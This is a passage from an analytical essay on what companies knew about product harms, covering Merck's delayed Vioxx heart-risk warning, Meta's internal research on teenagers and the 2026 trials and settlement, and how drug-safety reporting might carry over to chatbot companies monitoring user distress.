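Merck had reason to investigate as soon as it saw the VIGOR results in the spring of 2000, and its conduct suggests that it agreed. By May it had changed the rules of APPROVe to let patients take low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, and it told the researchers in its other ongoing studies to allow this too. APPROVe was a reasonable place to look for an answer because it had a placebo group and careful checks, but Merck had designed it to study polyps, and the answer took more than four years. A large trial designed to study heart attacks might have produced one sooner.

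By the summer of 2000 there was a strong case for telling doctors that patients had four or five times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen, whether rofecoxib raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. With all 20 cases included, a thousand patients who took rofecoxib for a year instead of naproxen would have about six more heart attacks and about eight fewer of the most dangerous stomach and gut events. Some patients would sensibly accept that exchange and others, especially those with heart disease, would not, but they could only choose if someone told them about it. The label did not carry the VIGOR heart-attack results until April 2002, although Merck could have added a warning earlier under the rule that the Supreme Court later relied on in *Wyeth*. The results of a randomised trial with 8,000 patients seem to count as "reasonable evidence of an association".

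Merck's defence is that it told the regulator, published the trial and issued press releases, and that the rest of the evidence was mixed. Pooled data from other trials had indeed shown no significant difference between rofecoxib and placebo, Bresalier and colleagues note, and observational studies had conflicting results. The mixed evidence is a decent argument against withdrawing the drug in 2000, but a much weaker one against a prominent warning, which would have left the drug available to people who needed it.

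Merck handled the withdrawal of Vioxx fairly well. It stopped selling the drug as soon as a placebo-controlled trial showed harm, without an order from the FDA. Merck was clearly late to warn about the risk. The accumulated evidence arguably justified an earlier withdrawal too, but the exact date is debatable.

### What carries over to a chatbot

A chatbot company has better data than Merck in some respects and much worse data in others. The comparison becomes difficult at the first step, the receipt of a report. The sister's email about Nora would easily qualify as an adverse event report because it identifies a person and a product and describes what went wrong, but classifier flags would not. The invented service with ten million users would flag more than 100,000 people a week, most of them in no danger. If every flag started a 15-day clock, the regulator would receive too many reports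 to find the ones that mattered. EMA similarly asks companies not to overload its channel for urgent safety issues with less urgent information. Some proposals for AI envisage a version of this rule for chatbots, which would have to define what counts as receiving a report. It could sensibly start with complaints from relatives and flags that an employee has reviewed.

"Unexpected" is also hard to apply to chatbots, because they have no equivalent of a drug's approved label, which lists its known harms. Either every serious event would count as unexpected, or the company would define the term for itself.

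Dose is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a drug. Merck's researchers counted leftover pills to check that patients had taken their 50 milligrams. A chatbot company can log every minute of use, but minutes are a poor measure of exposure, because two hours of recipes are different from two hours of talk about death at three in the morning. Researchers in a drug trial also set the dose, whereas Nora chose how much she used the chatbot, and loneliness may have led her to use it more. A steady rise in harm with dose is therefore good evidence that a drug is the cause, but weak evidence that a chatbot is, unless the company has assigned the amount or kind of use at random.

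Drug regulators use the proportional reporting ratio because they don't know how many people take each drug. A chatbot company knows how many people used each version on any day, so it can calculate rates directly, as OpenAI did for the prevalence figures it published in 2025. But it lacks data on outcomes. Hospitals diagnose and record heart attacks, and doctors report them to the drug's manufacturer. The chatbot company sees only what people type, so it can't tell whether a user who stops writing has recovered, switched to a competitor or died.

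As with Vioxx, the background rate of illness makes it hard to tell which harms the product caused. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a service with ten million American users who resembled the general population would have about 1,400 suicides a year among them even if it had no effect. Families would blame the chatbot for some of the suicides among its users, and they might sometimes be right, but no one could tell how often from the number of complaints. A randomised comparison could measure the effect if the harm is common enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in suicide flags from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent, like the one Nora's company found, a test needs about 200,000 users in each group, which a large chatbot company can arrange in an afternoon. To detect a doubling of suicides in a one-week test, the company would need nearly nine million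 users in each group and a way of finding out who had died. A company will therefore usually have good evidence about signs of distress long before it has any about deaths. If the rules required no action until there was evidence about deaths, they would give up the main advantage of this kind of product, which is that signs of harm can be detected early.

The hardest difference between drugs and chatbots to deal with is that chatbots keep changing. A tablet of Vioxx was the same in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could follow people on it for years. Patients in APPROVe took it for an average of 2.4 years. A chatbot company may alter its model or its instructions every week. Nora's decline took about three months, and she might have used a dozen versions in that time. A company could record the version used in every conversation, as drug makers record lot numbers, but this would not identify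 a harm that builds up slowly across versions. To detect that kind of harm, the company would have to keep some randomly chosen users on an older version for months, compare them with other users, and decide what to do about the two groups once the evidence began to suggest that one was faring worse.

Users also lose much less when a company reverses a chatbot update than when it withdraws a drug. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, people with arthritis lost a drug that worked and was easier on their stomachs, and that loss was a real reason to wait for firm evidence. A chatbot company that finds a problem in an update can usually restore the previous version within hours, and its users lose only what the update added, such as a slightly warmer tone. The company can therefore justify reversing a change on evidence closer to VIGOR than to APPROVe, before anyone has ruled out the innocent explanation.

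## Meta's internal research on teenagers, 2019 to 2025

Unlike Merck, which had to send its heart-attack data to a regulator, Meta had no duty in the United States to report what its researchers found when they began asking teenagers how Instagram, which it owns along with Facebook, made them feel. The public knows about that research mainly because employees copied it and lawsuits forced the company to hand it over. Chatbot companies now hold similar material, so it matters what Meta's studies could show and what the company did with them. Both Meta and its critics have overstated the results.

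### The body-image slides

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook (renamed Meta that October) with copies of thousands of internal documents, which she gave to Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. The Shorenstein Center counted 19 internal studies related to health in the documents. One slide became famous for its headline, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

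The figure came from a survey in 2019. School districts that are suing Meta put the sample at 22,410 users in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that argues one side of the case but quotes many company documents and much sworn testimony. Researchers asked people aged 13 and over whether they had experienced each of 12 problems. Those who had were asked whether Instagram made the problem better or worse, or made no difference. The "one in three" is therefore a third of the girls who already had trouble with body image, as the company's head of research pointed out in a public reply (Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*). Her figures give these results for teenage girls who reported each problem:

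| Problem | Instagram made it better | No difference | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

On 11 of the 12 problems, more girls said "better" than "worse". Raychoudhury was right to correct the headline, but the finding still matters. Vioxx prevented more ulcers than it caused heart attacks, but patients still needed to know about the heart attack risk.

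A second set of slides, from October 2019, combined a survey of about 2,600 American and British teenagers with interviews and focus groups involving 40 others. According to one slide, 6 per cent of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts and 13 per cent of British ones traced those thoughts to Instagram. When Facebook released the slides, it annotated each one and explained that the researchers had left out everyone who said that none of their problems began on Instagram. That alone roughly doubled the percentages. Only 16 respondents, 0.6 per cent of everyone surveyed, said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram. In their brief, the districts repeat the 6 per cent figure without mentioning this.

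The company also noted that it had emailed the survey to users whose addresses it had, and that it had recruited the 40 teenagers because they were struggling. On another slide, it reported that teenagers blamed Instagram "unprompted" for rising anxiety and depression. But the moderators' discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. The teenagers may have raised the subject first, but the company needed more evidence to call their answers "unprompted".

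Neither survey could show cause, because both asked only Instagram users what they thought Instagram did to them. A girl who dislikes her body may seek out pictures that make her feel worse, or blame the app for a feeling she would have had anyway. The company made this point repeatedly in its slides. But the same weakness affects the reassuring answers, since a lonely girl may say Instagram helps her even though it keeps her up until two in the morning. Raychoudhury contradicted herself when she wrote that the research did not measure causal relationships and, in the same post, that it "shows that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling".

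The body-image result is best understood as a safety signal. Girls were at least two and a half times as likely to answer "worse" for body image as for any of the other four problems in the table. General hostility to Instagram would not explain such a large gap. The result gave Meta good reason to run an experiment, and probably to try some cautious changes in the meantime.

Some employees proposed changes, including a cap on how much content from beauty and fashion influencers each Instagram user saw, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a *Wall Street Journal* report. In a work plan that the districts quote, a senior researcher recommended alerting people to the product's effects on them and giving them more control. The districts say Meta did not follow this advice. In its notes on the slides, Meta points to tools it introduced that let users limit sensitive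 content in Instagram's Explore section and opt out of some advertising topics. These tools do more to give users control than to alert them to the product's effects.

The notes angered the researchers who had done the work. In one note, the company warned that some conclusions might be "researcher speculation", and the researcher who wrote the survey of teenagers later testified that this made it sound as if they were "just guessing". Most of the statistical points in the notes are correct, but the notes would have been easier to accept as a sincere account of the research if the company had published them before the leak.

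### The survey of bad experiences

Haugen's slides were mostly about how teenagers felt, while Arturo Béjar's figures were about what had happened to them. He told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023) that from 2009 to 2015 he led the Facebook group that worked to keep users safe. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram.

That year Instagram's researchers surveyed 30,000 users, in May and again in October, about 18 kinds of bad experience. Teenagers reported significantly more bad experiences than adults in 11 of these categories. A much larger survey, which staff called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021. Existing measures counted posts that broke Instagram's rules. According to slides that became a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024), the new survey would also cover bad experiences with other causes and let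 staff track them every six months.

The districts put the number of respondents at nearly 250,000, while Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* gives 270,000. Among respondents aged 13 to 15, 13 per cent had received an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous week. In the same age group, 8.4 per cent had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, compared with 6.7 per cent of all respondents.

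Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, answered that the survey covered users worldwide and did not define an unwanted advance precisely. Both are fair objections to the exact number, but if a stricter definition removed half the cases, one child in sixteen would still have received an advance in a single week. The survey could not show how the advances affected anyone's mental health, or whether the children would have received fewer on another app. That evidence wasn't necessary, because the question was about what happened on Instagram, and Instagram controls who can message a 14-year-old there.

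The districts also call Meta's public estimate of suicide and self-harm content misleading, but this charge is weaker than it looks. Meta estimated that at most 0.05 per cent of views were of content that broke its rules on the subject, while 6.7 per cent of survey respondents reported seeing such material within a week. Both figures could be right, because one is a share of views and the other a share of people. If 0.05 per cent of views are of prohibited posts, someone who sees 20 randomly chosen posts a day has about a 6.8 per cent chance of seeing at least one prohibited post in a week (1 − 0.9995^140), even before allowing for upsetting posts that break no rule. Still, Meta published the share of views, and a parent would learn much more from the weekly figure.

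In the autumn of 2021, Béjar wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about a "critical gap" in how the company approached harm. He later emailed Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, the figure of one in eight for unwanted advances, according to the Journal. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, already knew the statistics, according to Malwarebytes. Béjar wanted Instagram to let users report these experiences inside the app, even when they broke no rule.

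He then asked to share his concerns with other staff. After weeks of negotiation with lawyers and the communications department, he got permission on condition that he leave out all the survey data. In his memo, he suggested how Instagram might help teenagers if they faced unwanted advances. The Journal reported that company guidance at the time was to keep research data closely held and never to assert a moral or legal duty to fix a problem.

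This episode is more troubling than the body-image slides, although its numbers received less publicity. Executives had the data, but the employees who designed Instagram's messages and reporting tools read about the problem as a hypothetical one. In a company that large, withholding a figure from the people who could act on it does much of the same damage as never collecting it.

### Project Mercury

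In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to test how Facebook affects people's lives. They would randomly choose some people to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month, while the rest carried on as usual. Nielsen, a research firm, would help them combine surveys with usage logs and data from participants' phones. Staff described the project as one of the company's first causal approaches to the question.

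According to the districts' brief, which became public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in pilot tests in 2020 reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then halted the project and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative around the company". Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, asked whether that could really explain the whole effect. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another wondered whether, if bad results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had kept their research to themselves.

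Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Stone disputed the districts' conclusion from the study in social media posts covered by Legal Reader. The company told Fast Company that the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

Meta has some grounds for complaining of selective quotation. The brief opens its account of addiction with a researcher's message, "IG is a drug". Politico reported that she called the remark sarcastic, according to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*. Workplace chat is poor evidence of what an experiment found, but the Mercury result comes from the researchers' slides.

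The complaint about the method is also serious. A study like this cannot use a placebo, because participants know they have stopped using Facebook. Those who have read that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better and say that they do. The pilot could not separate the effect of leaving Facebook from the effect of expecting to benefit, and it lasted only a week. The brief does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and it reports no results for teenagers in particular.

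Researchers can reduce this problem by asking participants beforehand what they expect, then checking whether those who expected no change also improve. They can also measure sleep and phone use, which depend less on what participants believe. The full study already included data from phones. The flaw Meta describes was a reason to redesign the study, but probably not to give up on the question.

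The result was also unsurprising, because *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) had already found in a randomised experiment that people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections reported greater wellbeing. Meta also took part in a similar but far larger experiment in the autumn of 2020, at about the time it stopped Mercury. Academics and Meta employees recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid more than a quarter of them to deactivate their accounts. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) reported that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of their emotional state.

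The average improvement of 0.060 standard deviations is small, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Reason (2025) took it as little evidence that social media hurts its users, and noted that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta. But the average could hide large effects on a few people. It would also be 0.060 if one person in twenty improved by 1.2 standard deviations and nobody else changed. The experiment was also part of an election study, so it is a poor guide to effects on 14-year-olds.

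This complicates the accusation that Meta buried the evidence. The company seems to have shelved its own study without telling anyone, but it cooperated with another study that pointed in the same direction and was published five years later. Scientists still disagree about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. Instagram calls the research mixed in *Using research to improve your experience*, and the Shorenstein Center cites several outside studies that found little link between social media and mental health. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the harm is large enough to change population-wide statistics.

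Meta's dealings with Congress are harder to defend. In December 2020 senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, or with signs of anxiety. The company answered "No" to both. The districts call this a lie. Mercury was not a study of teenage girls, and the 2019 surveys asked about perceived effects, so a lawyer could defend "No" as literally true. But the answer was still misleading, because the company gave it three months after the date on the pilot's slides.

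### Children in virtual reality, and the lawyers

In September 2025, six Meta whistleblowers alleged to Congress that, after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers had restricted and reshaped research on young users of its virtual-reality headsets. In written answers to the Senate, Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, described misleading revisions and the deletion of data to hide what the company knew.

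Meta replied that it had no blanket prohibition on research about children under 13 and had produced research on youth safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn answered that nobody had alleged a blanket ban. Lawyers had a legitimate reason for caution, because federal law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. A researcher who records a nine-year-old without consent may have to delete the recording. A company that would rather not know how many young children use its headsets could also use the rule as an excuse. But researchers can ask parents for consent, so the law is a better reason for doing studies carefully than for not doing them.

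Lawyers also affect what outsiders can find out later. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If a researcher emails a lawyer a survey result about unwanted advances and asks whether the company could be sued over it, the question and the lawyer's answer are privileged, but the survey result is not. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary discussion about product design doesn't make it privileged either. The boundary is less clear when a lawyer edits a report, since the edits may be legal advice, a way of softening the findings, or both.

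Attorney-client privilege also does not apply if the client used the lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a District of Columbia Superior Court judge applied this crime-fraud exception in the District's consumer-protection suit against Meta. She found grounds to believe that company lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings about teenagers in order to limit liability, and she refused to let Meta withhold the communications. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that no one had deleted any findings. The judge did not have to decide that Meta had committed fraud, because the exception requires far less proof than a verdict. If it required as much, plaintiffs would need the withheld documents to prove that they were entitled to see them.

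In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to review again its claims of privilege over 300 documents in the social media litigation. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the usual abbreviation for privileged documents. The hats are weak evidence of abuse, and the order is not a finding of it, since companies in large cases withhold thousands of documents and get some wrong. Privilege matters so much in cases about knowledge because punitive damages often depend on what senior people knew, and senior people tend to discuss bad findings with lawyers present.

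### The incentive not to look

Meta's defenders, and some of its critics, argue that if companies are penalized for what their research finds, they will stop studying whether their products cause harm, and the next harmful product will hurt more people before anyone notices. They say Meta hired good researchers and let them ask hard questions, and its opponents then used the answers against it. The states that settled with Meta in August 2026 had relied heavily on its internal research, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). A rival that had never surveyed teenagers would have had no such research to leak.

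Raychoudhury explained that internal slides highlight the worst results because they are meant to find things to improve. If any blunt headline may be shown to a jury, researchers will write vague ones, and the designers who need to understand the problem will miss it.

Some invented figures help show when the argument works. A company thinks there is a one in four chance that a feature harms teenagers, and removing it would cost $40 million. If the feature is harmful and the company keeps it, lawsuits will cost $60 million, or $160 million if the jury sees a study proving that the company knew about the harm.

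- Without a study, the company expects to lose a quarter of $60 million, which is $15 million.
- With a $1 million study, and prompt removal of the feature if it proves harmful, it expects to lose $11 million.
- With the same study and no removal, it expects to lose $41 million.

On these figures, the company should investigate if it is willing to act on what it finds, because the large penalty falls on a company that learns of the harm and continues anyway. But teenagers whom the feature hurt before the study can also use the study in their claims. If it adds $20 million to what they recover, the expected cost of investigating and acting rises to $16 million, and not investigating is cheaper again. The argument for not investigating is therefore strongest for products that have been on sale for years, and weakest for a new feature that a company can test before release.

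Companies' actions after 2021 only partly support the argument. Meta continued to study teenagers. In 2022 its researchers surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85 per cent of the American clinicians said social media can be addictive. In 2023 the researchers began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. More than a third said they used Instagram without paying much attention to how long they spent on it, and 28 per cent had trouble controlling their use. Parental supervision made no difference to either figure. Another Meta survey that year covered 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries.

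Fear of disclosure still affected this work. The study of 4,000 teenagers started only after what an internal document called a "senior leadership-level legal escalation". One employee objected to its catchy acronym, MYST, because it would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked. The districts say Meta never disclosed the results of that study or of the 12-country survey. None of the three projects randomly assigned anyone to use the apps less, so Meta kept counting teenagers who felt out of control without running the kind of trial that could show why. If the whistleblowers are right, Meta's virtual reality research suffered more.

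Outside researchers also lost access to social media data. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track public posts. Other companies may have drawn a different lesson, since OpenAI chose to publish figures on its users' distress in 2025.

Meta stopped Mercury in 2020, the year before Haugen left, when the public had not yet punished the company for any internal study of teenagers. Her leak therefore can't be the only reason Meta avoided studying harm to its users. Employees already feared a leak. Fear of embarrassment can suppress research without pressure from the courts, and more lenient laws would not remove that fear.

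One reply is to use the rule of constructive knowledge to raise the cost of not doing a study. If that cost rose from $60 million to $80 million in the example, the expected loss would be $20 million and the company would do better to look, even with the earlier victims' claims included. Plaintiffs already argue this way. In their brief, the districts accuse Snap, the maker of Snapchat, of "willful blindness", so doing little research does not guarantee that a company will avoid liability. But ignorance still reduces a company's liability to some extent, because a court has to guess what a study nobody ran would have found, and punitive damages usually require actual knowledge.

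Another option is to require companies to study harm to their users and disclose what they find, as the law does for drug companies. The European Union already requires the largest platforms to assess risks to minors each year and to give approved researchers access to some data. In the United States, Meta's settlement provides for an independent auditor with access to its internal data. In *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack object that Meta can keep material it considers confidential out of the public summaries. They also could not find the independent research foundation Meta had announced in the text of the agreement.

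Compulsory research also has a weakness when the company controls the measurements. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes another study done with Meta, in which 12 of the 30 authors were current or former employees and all the measurements ran through Meta's systems. The project's own evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission", even though the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

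The third reply is to protect companies that investigate honestly. American hospitals have a similar protection under a 2005 federal law, which shields the analyses of medical errors they send to patient safety organisations. Patients can still use their ordinary medical records in court. The other replies work worst when a study reveals harm already done, and a similar shield for technology companies would deal with that part of the incentive problem.

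An unconditional shield would also be easy to abuse. It would have let Meta keep the Mercury pilot secret for good. A sensible version would apply only if the company gave the full results to a regulator within a fixed time and acted on them. It would protect the company from punitive damages but still let injured users claim compensation. According to the districts, Meta disclosed nothing, so Mercury would not have qualified. A company would qualify if it ran the same pilot, reported it with all its flaws and started a better study.

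## The Meta trials and settlement of 2026

Leaks and court filings had made many of Meta's studies of teenagers public before any jury heard a case about the harm those studies described. Several such cases went to trial in 2026, and the three in the table rested on different legal grounds.

| Court | Who sued | Main claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe (state court) | New Mexico | Consumer protection; public nuisance | $375 million in penalties in March; $567 million to reduce the harm in August |
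| Los Angeles (state court) | A 20-year-old woman | Negligence | $6 million in March, from Meta and Google |
| Oakland (federal court) | 29 states | Deception; unfair practices; children's privacy | Settlement in the second week, on 26 August |

### What each claim has to prove

A deception claim starts from something the company told the public. The state then uses internal research to show that the facts were different.

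The statutes differ in how much a company must have known. California's False Advertising Law, one of the statutes behind the Oakland case, covers statements that a company knew, or with reasonable care would have known, were misleading. New Mexico's statute covers misleading statements "knowingly made", but the state's highest court includes those whose maker should have known they were misleading. Constructive knowledge can therefore be enough in both states. Lawyers still look for proof of actual knowledge, because jurors easily understand a case in which executives read one thing and then told parents another.

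A company that never mentions safety is hard to sue for deception, even if its data shows harm. If Nora's chatbot company had made no claims about loneliness or wellbeing, the growth team's last slide would not contradict anything the company had said publicly. The company could still lose a negligence suit, which doesn't require a public statement, but research on thousands of other people is weak evidence of what caused one plaintiff's injury.

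Public nuisance is an old claim against people who damage something the public shares, such as a river. A factory owner who admits to dumping waste can be as liable as one who hides it. The state has to show that the harm is widespread and unreasonable and that the defendant contributed substantially to it. It can use prevalence figures to help prove this and to estimate the cost of repairing the harm.

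### The verdicts in Santa Fe and Los Angeles

New Mexico was the first state to take Meta to trial over harm to children. The Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation, so it depends on how many times Meta broke the law and is not an estimate of how much harm the company did.

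A judge decided the nuisance claim. He compared Meta to a polluting factory and ordered changes to its platforms, including limits on teenagers' time and notifications (Insurance Journal, *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims*, 2026). In April, Meta had threatened to pull its apps from New Mexico rather than make court-ordered changes.

The nuisance award is probably the more vulnerable of the two on appeal, because courts disagree about whether nuisance law applies to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it considered nuisance law unsuited to claims about products.

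The plaintiff in Los Angeles said that more than a decade of nonstop use of Instagram, YouTube and other sites had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. To avoid Section 230, her lawyers blamed the products' design instead of users' posts. Half of the $6 million was punitive damages, so the jury must have concluded that Meta and Google were more than careless. Meta said it would appeal both the Los Angeles and the Santa Fe verdicts.

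The sum is trivial for companies of that size, but more than 3,000 individuals and families have similar claims against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok. At $6 million each, those claims would cost $18 billion. Many are surely worth less, and some will fail because the plaintiff can't prove causation.

### The Oakland trial

Fortune (2026) reported that California's lawyer told the Oakland jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm. "Hook" and "hold" refer to the unfair-practices claim, which concerned features that encourage compulsive use. "Harvest" refers to the privacy claim and "hide" to the deception claim. Only the deception claim depended on a difference between what Meta knew and what it told the public.

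California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought the consumer-protection claims, and 29 states brought the privacy claims, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The federal children's privacy law applies to services aimed at children under 13, and to other services only if their operators have actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's data. The operator of a general-audience service therefore gets some legal protection by not finding out its users' ages.

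The states' 2023 complaint quotes some of Meta's internal documents, and Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) gives three examples:

- Mark Zuckerberg allegedly vetoed a ban on filters that imitate plastic surgery, although Meta had consulted 21 independent experts who warned of potentially severe effects on adolescents and people with eating disorders.
- An internal document called "Problematic Facebook Use" stated that smartphone notifications made teenagers inattentive and hyperactive and reduced their wellbeing.
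- Other documents described a strategy of using teenagers' "higher tolerance for notifications" to keep them on the platform.

The alleged veto is strong evidence of what the chief executive knew. It would matter for punitive damages, but it doesn't prove deception unless Meta also misled the public about its filters. The notification documents support the unfair-practices claim well, because they suggest that one part of the company was exploiting a habit that another part thought was harmful. The quotation does not show whether Meta had tested notifications itself or was summarising outside research, but the difference hardly matters for proving knowledge.

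Jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and from Arturo Béjar, whose survey of bad experiences had found many unwanted sexual advances. They also heard from employees who had studied how teenagers used tools meant to curb problematic use. The states' lawyers expected to call Zuckerberg, but the parties settled on 26 August, just over a week into a trial that was due to last until October.

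Meta had calculated that a defeat could cost it up to $1.4 trillion in penalties, roughly its entire market value. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a report that the four states were seeking about $200 billion. A one in ten chance of losing $200 billion has an expected cost of $20 billion, more than Meta agreed to pay. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of what the jury would have decided.

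The judge approved it within hours (Ruwitch, 2026). Her approval did not settle whether the allegations were true either. According to the parties' joint motion, published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2026), a court decides whether such a judgment is fair, reasonable and equitable and consistent with the law.

### What Meta agreed to

The settlement is a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the parties negotiated. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Insurance Journal reported that one of the states, Tennessee, was nearing the end of its own trial against Meta in Nashville. Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if rival platforms accept similar restrictions and payments. The $18 billion figure in many headlines includes a separate deal with Texas.

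Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Under the agreement, its terms do not set a standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable company. A family suing over an injury in 2022 therefore can't use the agreement as proof that Meta should already have been blocking its apps at night. American rules of evidence also generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, though they may use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that.

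Colorado Attorney General Weiser welcomed Meta's "decision to accept responsibility" in *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026), but Meta had expressly not accepted responsibility. According to News From The States, the District of Columbia's attorney general said Meta's own research had "confirmed" that its platforms were addictive and harmful. "Confirmed" is too strong, because the research consisted mostly of surveys and included one short, flawed experiment.

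Still, several of the new rules address problems that Meta's staff or advisers had pointed out. The California Attorney General's Office lists the main ones in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| What Meta had learned or been told | What the judgment requires for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Experts warned about filters that imitate plastic surgery | No such filters |
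| Notifications made teenagers inattentive | No notifications from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, by default |
| A third of girls with body-image problems said Instagram made them worse | Hidden like counts by default; the option of a feed that is not personalised |
| 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week | An answer within six hours to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content |
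| Parental supervision made no difference to whether teenagers could control their use | A two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift |

The limits in the last row apply unless a parent actively removes them, so a teenager whose parents do nothing gets the full restrictions. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, told Gioino that the settlement was too focused on tools for parents. Meta's own study also found that parents' supervision did not help, but that is a better argument against optional supervision tools than against restrictions that are on from the start.

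Fairplay's complaint about recommendations is stronger. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, but the personalised one is still the default, and most people never change default settings. The judgment also leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

### Making Meta find out who its users are

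The judgment will also change what Meta knows about its users' ages. Within a year, the company must use age checks to sort users in the participating states into adults, teenagers and children under 13. It must delete the accounts of children under 13. If new users have not completed a check after two weeks, Meta must treat them as teenagers, whatever age they gave.

Age checks that Meta buys from other companies must not wrongly pass more than 3 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 as adults, or more than 10 per cent of those aged 16 or 17. The limits for Meta's own methods are slightly looser. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, points out that there is no limit on how many adults can be wrongly classed as teenagers. Those adults can only appeal.

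This removes much of the advantage of not knowing that a user is a child, but it also reduces users' privacy. Meta must watch adult accounts for behaviour suggesting that their owners are minors, and EFF objects that a case about an intrusive company has ended with an order for more surveillance. The agreement requires Meta to delete data collected only for age checks, but it allows a "reasonable" time for deletion and some exceptions. A regulator cannot easily avoid this conflict between privacy and child protection, because a company that must protect children has to find out which users are children.

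One rule is particularly relevant to chatbots because it turns the company's knowledge about one person into a duty to tell someone who might help. Meta must notify a parent when a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's repeatedly searches for material about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The duty does not cover teenagers who have not linked their accounts, and those who don't trust their parents are probably the least likely to do so. Linking also shows parents the usernames of everyone who messages their child. EFF sees this as a serious loss of privacy, while a parent worried about sexual advances from strangers might see it as the most useful feature.

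### What the auditor can see

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will jointly choose an independent auditor. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor can interview staff and examine Meta's systems, raw data, internal documents and communications as needed to check that Meta is carrying out the agreement. It can take its concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a corrective plan, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

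This is far more access than outsiders had before. Frances Haugen had to copy documents secretly, and Béjar was allowed to share his concerns with colleagues only if he left out the survey data. The agreement protects employees who talk to the auditor, so someone in Béjar's position could now take such data to the auditor, who has the power to examine it.

The auditor does not get material covered by attorney-client privilege. Some such exclusion is reasonable, since Meta needs confidential legal advice about the agreement itself. But if company lawyers altered findings about teenagers, the auditor might not see their edits. A District of Columbia judge had found grounds to believe that Meta's lawyers once did this. The auditor should still get the raw survey data, and could notice that something is missing by comparing it with the final report.

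A more serious limitation is that the auditor's job is to check compliance. Suppose Meta repeats Béjar's survey in 2027 and its youngest teenagers report as many unwanted sexual advances as in 2021. Meta could still be complying with the agreement if it had answered their reports on time, checked their ages accurately and switched on every required setting.

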